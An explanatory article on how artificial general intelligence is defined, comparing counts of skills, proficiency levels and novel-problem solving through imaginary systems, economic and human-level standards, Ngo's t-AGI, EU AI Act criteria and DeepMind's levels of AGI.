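# Defining general intelligence for AI by number of skills, proficiency and the ability to solve new problems

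## Skills, proficiency and new problems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can handle many kinds of problem, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which handles only one. Researchers roughly agree on this but disagree about what "general" requires. Some count the skills a system has, while others consider how good it is at each skill or how it handles problems that nothing prepared it for. A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so two people can agree on the facts about a system but disagree about whether it is AGI.

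In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. Musser pointed out in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### Where the term came from

The founders of AI research in the 1950s and 1960s wanted machines with roughly the mental range of a human. One early attempt, the General Problem Solver, split a goal into subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each piece. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. But it did not learn, and Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, judged that its rigidity limited the problems it could handle. Japan's Fifth Generation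 computer project also missed its goals. As a result, according to Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, most of the field grew wary of ambitious projects and turned to problems confined to single domains. Some researchers welcomed the change because it brought more rigour. A minority thought the field had given up its subject and called the new mainstream "narrow AI".

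The minority needed a name for their work. In about 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on AI with broad capabilities, under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel gives this account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) differs slightly, crediting the term jointly to Goertzel, Legg and a third contributor to the book, Peter Voss. Goertzel learned some years later that the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might upset the military balance between states.

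One alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. But its natural opposite is "weak AI", and Goertzel thought it needlessly insulting to call a program like the chess machine Deep Blue weak. Philosophers were also using "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the general factor, or *g*, of psychology, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. But the word mainly served to separate the field from work on specific problems. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide to the field that he last updated in February 2026, many AGI researchers regard AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added to make that distinction.

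### Why "general" stayed loose

The term AGI was useful before it had a precise definition. Everyone in the small AGI community could tell their projects from a program for medical diagnosis, and Wang and Goertzel treated the exact meaning of AGI as a question for the field to investigate. Two decades after the naming, Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, still found several related meanings in use and no accepted definition. AGI could mean roughly the sort of general intelligence that humans have, intelligence not confined to a specific set of tasks, the capacity to carry what one has learned into very different contexts, or the capacity to take a broad view and interpret a task in the light of the wider world. He did not think this looseness did much harm, since biologists study viruses without a precise definition of life. That seems right about research, but the looseness is more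 of a problem when a company announces that AGI has arrived, because the claim is true or false only relative to some definition.

A deeper obstacle to precision was that no real system is completely general. Every system, including a person, handles some kinds of problem better than others. Pennachin and Goertzel conceded in the book that launched the term AGI that human intelligence is "not all that general". For example, most people estimate probabilities badly when the question is abstract, but do much better when the same question concerns a familiar social situation. Yampolskiy (2020) goes further in *Human ≠ AGI*, arguing that humans are not general intelligences. He opens with a remark by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that human intelligence is "nowhere near general".

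If complete generality is out of reach, "general" has to mean general over some range of problems, and somebody has to choose the range. Wang finds four choices in circulation:

- All problems whatsoever. Critics like to attack this one, but Wang knows of no AGI research that has proposed it.
- All problems that humans can solve. This is the intuitive reading and the one behind much of the excitement about large language models (LLMs), the systems that produce text in chatbots. Its critics object that it makes people the measure of intelligence.
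- All problems that a computer could in principle solve. The reading is exact, and it fits AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Unfortunately no computer can run AIXI.
- All problems that one can represent to the system, where it only has to be able to *try*. Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, aims at this. He grants that critics find the idea vague.

A machine that could do everything people can do would meet the human standard but might still fall far short of the computable one.

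### The basic terms

A *task* is a single kind of problem with a way of telling success from failure. Multiplying two three-digit numbers is a task, because anyone can check the answer. A *skill* is the ability to succeed at a family of related tasks. Arithmetic, for example, includes multiplication, long division and adding up a bill.

*Proficiency* is how well a system performs a skill. It can be expressed on a scale, such as the share of test questions the system gets right, or relative to a *comparison group*, such as median adults, skilled adults, or the best human in each field. The choice of group can change the result considerably. A program that translates 40% of a set of Finnish sentences correctly would beat the median adult, who knows no Finnish, but fall far short of a professional translator. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" for comparison. A post on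 the forum LessWrong, *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, criticizes a much stricter standard that a definition can set by accident. If AGI must have the abilities of *any* human, it must have Einstein's, so almost no human would meet a standard that sounds like ordinary human ability.

*Breadth* is the number of distinct skills that a system has at or above a stated proficiency. Skills can't be counted without a threshold for what qualifies as having one. A system can have high proficiency and little breadth, or the reverse. Pocket calculators, as Musser notes, are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He adds that many people now conflate breadth with proficiency and use "AGI" to mean a machine far cleverer than any person.

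A *novel problem* is one that neither the system's training nor its designers prepared it for. Both conditions are necessary, because a program that was never trained may still succeed only because a programmer foresaw the problem and wrote in the answer. Novelty also depends on the system, since a crossword clue may be new to one model but appear with its answer in another's training data. The idea goes back to the start of the field. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that an AGI should be able to get better at novel types of problems as it gains experience with them.

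### Four imaginary systems

An example with ten familiar skills shows how far these quantities can diverge. The skills are arithmetic, spelling, chess, translation from French, map reading, summarising a news article, planning a timetable, recognising faces, following a recipe and writing a business letter. Each skill has a test, scored as the percentage of tasks that a system completes.

System A scores 40% on each of ten skills. System B scores 100% on arithmetic, spelling, chess and translation, and 0% on the other six. Both average 40%, since B's average is (4 × 100 + 6 × 0) / 10 = 40.

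Which system has more skills depends on the minimum proficiency that counts as having a skill. If the minimum is 30%, A is much broader, with ten skills to B's four. If it is 50%, A has none and B still has four. A's count drops to zero once the minimum passes 40%, while B's stays at four for any minimum from just above zero to 100%. Anyone who reports that one system is "more general" than the other has therefore chosen a minimum, even if they don't state it.

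A graph with the bar on the horizontal axis and the number of skills that clear it on the vertical axis shows why the average misses this. A's graph is a rectangle ten skills high that ends at 40, and B's is four skills high and ends at 100. Both have an area of 400, and the average is that area divided by the total number of skills, so both average 40. The average doesn't reflect the rectangle's shape, which distinguishes a system that does everything poorly from one that does a few things perfectly. Which system is preferable depends on the use. An office that needs translations it can trust would choose B, while someone who wants a machine with at least some grasp of whatever comes up would choose A. Real AI models have some of B's unevenness, which people in the field call a jagged profile.

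Two more systems, C and D, both score 70% on each of the ten skills. A tester then gives them 20 problems unfamiliar to both. C solves none and D solves 12.

| System | Scores on the ten familiar skills | Average | Skills at 30% or above | Skills at 50% or above | Unfamiliar problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% on all ten | 40% | 10 | 0 | not tested |
| B | 100% on four, 0% on six | 40% | 4 | 4 | not tested |
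| C | 70% on all ten | 70% | 10 | 10 | 0 of 20 |
| D | 70% on all ten | 70% | 10 | 10 | 12 of 20 |

A more careful summary would have been enough to separate A from B, but C and D have the same ten scores, so any number calculated from those scores (an average, a count, the lowest of the ten) will be the same for both. Telling C and D apart requires a different kind of test.

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, described a hypothetical machine similar to system C. In MIRI's *What is AGI?*, researchers combine the best narrow programs of the day into a "Kludge AI" that is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI did not consider it generally intelligent, because it would not necessarily transfer what it learned in one domain to another or solve problems outside its repertoire.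 Extra hardware would improve the Kludge AI at many of its tasks at once, so its abilities would probably rise and fall together, much as human test scores do. Correlated scores would then be weak evidence that a machine has general intelligence. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains that a system can become skilled without general intelligence because developers can "buy" skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

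The test with unfamiliar problems also has weaknesses. It has only 20 problems, and if they are a fair sample, a system able to solve 14% of such problems would still score zero about one time in twenty. C may therefore be somewhat more capable than its score suggests, though luck could hardly explain the gap between C and D. It is harder to establish that the problems were new. If D's training data contained close copies of the 12 it solved, its score reflects preparation, and the two systems may be more alike than the table suggests. Even if the problems were new, they were all number puzzles, so they are weak evidence of how well D would handle other unfamiliar tasks, such as working in a kitchen it had never seen.

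### How the definitions divide

Older definitions set the standard at human level, so a system is an AGI once it can do what people can do. Others treat a system as general when it handles enough modalities, which are forms of input or output such as text, images, sound or movement. A third kind counts skills and grades proficiency at them against a comparison group. Similarly, *A Definition of AGI* scores ten cognitive abilities taken from the study of human intelligence and adds the scores into a single percentage. The remaining definitions are based on how well a system solves new problems or how efficiently it learns new skills. Some critics would rather drop generality as a standard.

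These definitions differ on three points. The first is which skills count as distinct, since splitting arithmetic into five skills changes every count that includes it. The second, which A and B illustrate, is whether breadth and proficiency belong in one measure and, if so, how to combine them. The third is whether broad skill brings the ability to solve new problems. If it reliably does, machines like C should be rare, and testing a long enough list of familiar skills would give a fair indication of how well a machine solves new problems.

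## Human-level performance and lists of modalities as definitions

The best argument for defining AGI by human level is that humans are the only example of general intelligence that almost everyone accepts. Yampolskiy disputes this, but people who ask whether a machine is generally intelligent usually have humans in mind as the model. A comparison with humans also needs no theory of intelligence. A tester can give a person and a program the same contract to summarise and compare the results without knowing how either did it.

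The human standard also makes the term relevant outside the field, because employers can use a machine in place of people if it can do what people do.

### Work as the measure

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in which AI programs have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He offered it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program has to pass for human in conversation. The fraction of these jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress toward human-level AI. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs from an American job bank, which ranges from financial examiner and computer programmer to dishwasher and roofer's helper. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and he answered that "humans do all of those things".

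He later loosened the test so that machines only had to be able to do the jobs, whether or not anyone used them for it. MIRI explains that he did this partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested making the test concrete with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It admitted that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass all the exams for a long list of jobs. But it argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train itself much faster because it would have near-perfect memory and no need for sleep.

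That defence changes the test from which jobs a system can already do to which jobs it could learn. Nilsson also wanted educable systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each. But both approaches could get the same score on a test that measures the fraction of jobs a system can do. A company with 22 unrelated programs, one for each job in his sample, would score 100% on that sample, even though its collection of programs would be much like MIRI's Kludge AI.

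The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether to measure "most" by workers, occupations or wages, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a country has 100 workers in ten occupations: 30 cashiers, 30 clerks and five people in each of the other eight. Cashiers and clerks earn 20,000 a year and everyone else earns 60,000. A machine that outperforms people only in cashier and clerk jobs covers 60% of the workers, 20% of the occupations and a third of the wages (1.2 million out of 3.6 million), so it does "most" of the work only if measured by workers.

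Well-informed people have disagreed about whether the same system meets this definition. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied that it did not.

The wording became a commercial problem too, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the attempts to make this workable. According to documents reported in December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration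 of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft independent of technological progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. The day before this change, OpenAI's chief executive had published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which kept AGI in the company's mission but did not define it. The profit test was easy to check, but it measured how much money a system could make, so a sufficiently lucrative narrow system could have passed it.

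Human-level ability may also not predict the replacement of workers at all. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* includes the objection that a new technology seldom just does what people did, and often transforms the whole process. Online check-in took over much of the work of airline desk staff, although no machine could do everything a desk clerk does. If that is typical, the economic consequences may come well before human-level ability in some trades and well after it in others. The human standard is linked to employment, but only loosely, so the link gives only moderate support to the standard as a definition.

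### Which people?

A standard based on "what people can do" must specify which people. An example with three imaginary adults, each scored out of 100 on three skills, is enough to show why.

| | Chess | Cooking | Car repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| Ben | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| Carla | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| Best of the three | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Median of the three | 30 | 40 | 40 |

A definition that requires an AI to do anything *any* human can do sets the bar at the "best" row. That standard demands Einstein's abilities, and nobody in the table comes near it either. One can defend it as a test of whether AI systems together can do everything that people together can do. This is a sensible question, and Nilsson's reply to his colleagues seems to assume it, but it can't be the test of whether a single mind is general, because every human mind would fail.

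Requiring median performance in every skill also excludes people. Ana falls short of the median in cooking, Ben in car repair and Carla in chess, so none of the three would qualify. Fewer people qualify as the number of skills grows. If ten skills were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would reach the median in all ten. Skills are related, but even if every pair of the ten had a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would reach it in all ten, assuming normally distributed scores.

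Each of the three reaches the median in two skills out of three, so all of them meet a definition that requires median performance only in most skills. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses this more forgiving standard and describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. A system may then be very poor at a large minority of tasks and still qualify.

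The LessWrong post against definitions that exclude most humans argues that a definition of general intelligence should include ordinary people, because they are the standard examples of it. The post also argues that if the first named milestone is a machine that can match any genius, people will keep saying "not AGI yet" while systems pass a series of important but unnamed points. It proposes names for some of them. "Baby AGI" can solve novel problems at a level well within the human range, "weak AGI" reasons as well as a typical person but may lack such things as long-term memory, and "strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer. On this scale, a machine on a par with the best humans would already be a superintelligence.

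One reader replied that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans, because the things humanity does that are worth worrying about or hoping for, such as new science and new weapons, come from abilities that most people lack. The reader added that people had read for years that AGI might kill everyone, so they will assume that anything called AGI has the abilities in those warnings. The post's author answered that the best-known warnings were about superintelligence, as in the title of Nick Bostrom's book, and that two terms are better than a single muddled one.

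The author seems to have the stronger argument about what the term means. Great scientists differ from other people mainly in their proficiency at certain things, and someone who will never prove a theorem can still cope with a wide range of problems. But the lower standard does carry the danger raised in the reply. A policymaker who learns that AGI has arrived and sees little change may conclude that the warnings were false, even though they concerned a different kind of system.

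### Learnable skills and time limits

The median adult is also a poor benchmark for skills that most people have never learned, such as Finnish or chess. Yet nearly everyone could learn chess, and people would expect an AGI to play at least passably. A LessWrong commenter therefore suggested comparing the system with the median person after a month of training, on every task done at a computer.

This works well for chess but less well for skills that take years to learn. The median person is still a bad lawyer after a month of studying law, and a system that matched that person would pass. It is also unclear whether the system gets a month of training too. If it doesn't, it must already have every skill, whereas if it does, the test measures how well it learns. A good reason to let both train is that neither a system nor a new employee could know an organisation's confidential procedures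 in advance. The "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* includes training. For example, the system might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with continuing feedback. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

AI researcher Richard Ngo compares AI systems with human experts but limits the experts' time, which makes the standard easier to meet. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he defines a "t-AGI" as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time *t* to do the task. Because *t* can vary, generality is a matter of degree under this definition.

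| Time the experts have | Examples of what the system has to do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | answer trivia questions, recognise objects in pictures |
| 1 minute | answer questions about a short text, look up facts |
| 1 hour | sit exams, diagnose patients, learn the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | review a scientific paper, develop a new app |
| 1 month | become proficient in a new field, supervise a large project |
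| 1 year | almost everything |

He stops at a year because longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be split into parts that don't need the full context. He adds a second number to describe abilities beyond those of individuals, so a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together for time *t*. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

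Ngo uses experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that "better than most humans at coding" is a poorly defined standard. Ordinary people can still qualify for some small value of *t*, because the time limit applies only to the experts and the system may take as long as it likes. On many questions, an ordinary adult with a good library and no deadline could probably beat experts who had one second each. An underrated advantage of the scheme is that it can place a person and a machine on the same scale without assuming that either is an expert at everything.

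Commenters on Ngo's post found two serious difficulties. One is that the time measured for a task leaves out preparation. The physicist Edward Witten can give a one-second answer about string theory that draws on decades of thought, so a one-second task may be far harder than it looks. Ngo replied that it is unfair to compare a system with an expert on questions chosen to fit what that expert has been studying, and that the fair test is to give the system the whole month or year of study as its task.

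The other difficulty is that tasks of equal length can differ in kind. Summarising a 10,000-page book and working out the design principles of a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might each take a person a month. The critic expected language models to manage the summary fairly soon but never the lidar design, because that requires building up concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo thought the critic underrated what the summary requires, since an expert given a month would also build up a rich set of concepts about the book. He claimed only that AI would become able to do different one-month tasks closer together in time than one might otherwise expect, not all at once.

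The prediction of "never" may be wrong, but the objection would still matter to the definition. The two tasks differ in how much the system has to work out for itself, and hours are only a rough guide to that. Another commenter raised a similar case at the top of the scale. Becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes more than a year, so a machine could conceivably do every existing job and still be unable to learn a new profession.

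### Lists of modalities

Ngo restricts his comparison to cognitive tasks, which is a large restriction because at least eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly manual, including dishwasher, farm worker and small engine repairer. Early ideas of AGI usually included such work. In the "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

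Definitions by modality treat the list of modalities a system handles as a measure of its generality. This is natural because each new form of input or output lets a system do a whole new class of tasks. A system that handles only text can't tell whether a mole in a photograph looks suspicious, notice that an engine sounds wrong or pick up a cup.

In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the leading models of the time, such as ChatGPT and Claude, were already general in five ways: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the modalities they handled, the languages they used and their ability to follow new instructions. The most popular models worked with images and text, some also processed audio and video, and some were connected to robotic sensors and motors. Agüera y Arcas and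 Norvig argued that such models could in principle handle any known modality, because engineers can convert each kind of signal into units that the model can process.

The essay does not treat the list as sufficient. It calls for a "multidimensional scorecard" instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and describes the ability to learn a task from instructions or a few examples as especially important. Its strongest claim, which is narrower than the title suggests, is that the models were competent at nearly any *information* task that people can do, that can be posed and answered in natural language, and that has a measurable result. This excludes physical tasks such as making coffee. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting".

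Handling every modality on a list is neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. A person blind from birth lacks one of the main items on any such list but is still generally intelligent. Blindness rules out some tasks, like judging the mole, but the person can still reason, plan and learn across an enormous range of others. Conversely, a program could accept text, photographs, recordings, video and signals from a robot arm, and do nothing but report the size of each file. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's "in principle" has a milder form of the same weakness, since a model that can receive a signal from a motor may still be unable to use the motor for anything. The modalities a system accepts affect which tasks it can attempt, but they don't determine how well it does them.

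### General-purpose models in EU law

Legislators had to define generality in the European Union's AI Act because it places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", a category much wider than AGI. Article 3(63), quoted in full on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *General-purpose AI models*, requires that a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This defines generality by breadth, with a minimum proficiency, and doesn't require any particular modality. The preamble mentions modalities only to support the definition. The EU AI Act's *Recital 99* gives large generative models as a typical example because they can flexibly generate text, audio, images or video, and so adapt to many tasks.

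Companies need to know whether their models fall under the law, but its wording drew heavy criticism as too vague. The European Commission responded with guidelines in July 2025. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission concluded that it was not feasible to give a precise list of the characteristics that would qualify a model. Instead, it chose two criteria that are easier to check. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

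The figure of 10²³ operations comes indirectly from the Act. Its preamble treats a model as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and its developers trained it in a certain way on a large amount of data. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that training a model of that size on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ operations. The Commission first proposed 10²² and raised the figure after a public consultation. The research organisation Epoch AI counted at least 201 models that had used 10²³ operations and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

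Neither indicator measures generality, and the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission accepts that a model above the threshold may fall outside the law if it lacks significant generality. A very large model that could only transcribe speech would be an obvious candidate for exclusion, since it generates text but performs only one task. The Commission also accepts that a smaller model may fall under the law if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

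Compute and modality therefore serve as evidence, while the definition still rests on the range of tasks. This is a reasonable use for a list of modalities, and probably the best one. Hard cases still have to be decided by the Act's wording, which gives no number for "a wide range", no rule for when two tasks are "distinct" and no comparison group for "competently".

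## Counting skills and grading proficiency

Several researchers have proposed definitions that are more exact than the AI Act about how well a system must perform. Under these definitions, a system is more general if it can do more tasks to a chosen standard.

One advantage of this view is that it treats generality as a matter of degree, so nobody has to decide exactly when machines became intelligent. Like a comparison with humans, the count doesn't depend on how a system works. People can also check the claim one task at a time. Someone who doubts that a system can draft contracts can ask it to draft some, without testing its other skills.

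*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises definitions by performance but also offers a practical defence of them. The argument is that if a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid cognitive jobs, requiring some further mark of generality looks like denying an obvious fact on metaphysical grounds.

### The levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) developed this view in detail in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. After reviewing nine earlier definitions, they concluded that generality matters only together with performance. A chatbot that attempts both programming and mathematics but is often wrong is not yet proficient enough at either. Their scheme therefore rates systems on both breadth and performance. Breadth is either narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of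 non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). Performance has five levels, plus a level zero for non-AI systems such as calculators.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
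| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The fourth level had the name "Virtuoso" until a revision in September 2025.

From the second level up, the percentiles refer only to people who have the skill. A system's written English, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This also works for Finnish and chess, because people who never learned them are left out of the comparison. But someone still has to decide who counts as skilled. The median tournament chess player is much stronger than the median person who knows how the pieces move, so the same program could be Expert when compared with everyone who knows the moves but fall short of Competent when compared with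 tournament players.

The word "skilled" is also easy to overlook. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, which compares it with people in general rather than with people who draw. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a DeepMind report, uses "AGI" to mean the Competent level but describes this as the median human level on most cognitive tasks. That standard is far easier to meet for a skill like Finnish, which most people don't speak.

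A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at tasks such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classed the chatbots as "Emerging AGI". These ratings are now out of date, and they were approximate even then because there was no standard set of tasks for measuring performance.

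The levels can still clear up some arguments in which people use "AGI" to mean different levels of performance. Morris and colleagues assign the Emerging level to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived, and the Exceptional level to OpenAI's standard of outperforming humans at most valuable work.

Morris and colleagues regard the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. They group it with other metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask for help, which a system uses to manage its own thinking. But it is unclear whether a system could lack these abilities and still earn a level. They call metacognitive abilities prerequisites in their principles, but when they discuss testing, they leave open whether any task should be compulsory.

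If learning is optional and only three tasks on a list of 100 test it, a system that can't learn could still succeed at the other 97. The imaginary system C, which did well on ten familiar skills and solved no unfamiliar problems, might then earn a high level. If learning is compulsory, C fails, but the definition no longer rests on a count of skills alone.

### Degrees of breadth

The two-column scheme puts AlphaGo, which plays one board game, in the same "narrow" column as Alexa, which answers questions, sets timers and plays music. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the scheme a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. They argue that a specialised system may do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to affect many sectors at once, whereas a general-purpose one can carry risks from one field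 to another. Regulators therefore need to know *how* general a system is to decide whether to write rules for one sector or for all of them. They propose five levels of generality above zero.

| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | no task in any domain | |
| G.1 | one task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
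| G.3 | several domains that call on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | the majority of human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks in every domain | |

This is an improvement at the bottom of the scale, where it separates a Go program from a self-driving car, which has to steer, plan routes and obey traffic rules. Higher up, the scale is still coarse. G.3 covers everything from a handful of domains to just under half of them, and the interesting differences between chatbots are likely to fall within that range. ChatGPT-3.5 could only converse, while the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assessed could also operate a web browser, yet both are at G.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record the difference on their separate scales for autonomy, goal complexity and effect on the environment.

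Their levels also lack percentiles, using "mastery" and operating "successfully" to describe proficiency instead. They therefore divide breadth more finely than the levels of Morris and colleagues but define proficiency less precisely. A tester could combine the two by reporting how many domains a system handles at the Competent level, how many at the Expert level and so on.

### Helping with a task and completing it

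Any count of the tasks an AI can do depends on what "can do" means. In the LessWrong post *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, the user tailcalled distinguishes two senses. Horizontal generality is the ability to contribute to many different tasks, and vertical generality is the ability to complete a task efficiently with little outside help.

The post lists three example tasks: invent and deploy a profitable AI system, build a skyscraper, and be a cat, which includes catching mice and raising kittens. A cat contributes only to the last, so its horizontal generality is 1. A calculator helps with the other two and scores 2, while a superintelligence scores 3. Vertical generality is the share of a task's cognitive steps that something can perform. A cat can do nearly all the thinking that being a cat requires. A calculator's share of building a skyscraper is tiny, because it can do the sums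 but can't find the land, obtain the permits or organise the digging.

If a system gets credit for every task it helps people do, a calculator counts as more general than a cat. Such a count may measure usefulness, but it seems a poor measure of intelligence. Counting the skills a system has requires a standard closer to completing a task than helping with it, and tests made of short questions can overstate how many skills meet that standard. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a system gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the system completes the whole task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), even though it would score about 95% on a test of single steps.

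Completion is also hard to judge because it is unclear where a task ends. One commenter suggested that an AI able to improve its own software would be vertically general at AI research. tailcalled doubted this, because people would still supply its electricity and hardware. The commenter replied that a cat doesn't make its own air or water either. tailcalled saw a difference between getting resources from indifferent surroundings and having a larger organisation you belong to supply them. But tailcalled accepted that an AI that paid for its own computing by selling its services might be as vertically general as an animal. Whether a system can complete a task "without help" therefore depends partly on what the tester counts as help rather than as part of the surroundings.

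### Ten tasks and a pass mark

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks for a bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. In December 2024 they bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if AI can't, and Marcus gives $2,000 if it can. Both agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

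They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. In the order of their list, these are:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it; do much the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
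- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by working with a non-expert.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus had proposed most of the material for the ten tasks earlier, as tests of AGI and of intelligence on a par with leading humans. He and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Six of the ten tasks involve understanding stories or writing prose, and other people might reasonably have included planning a journey or teaching a child.

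Some of the rules make it harder to win with a collection of specialised programs. Ten completely separate systems would not count. Developers may tailor a system to a task, since nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without having seen a film, but they may use only modest resources. The bet's suggested limits are a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges decides the outcome and may also comment on how general the successful systems are.

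Passing requires a great deal of proficiency as well as breadth. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks, including at least two of the hardest four. Even if one of those is converting the proofs, the system must also write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. One reader objected that any of these three would show more than AGI, verging on superintelligence. Probably no living person could score eight. The list is therefore better for confirming generality than for ruling it out, since a system that scored six could still be as general as most people.

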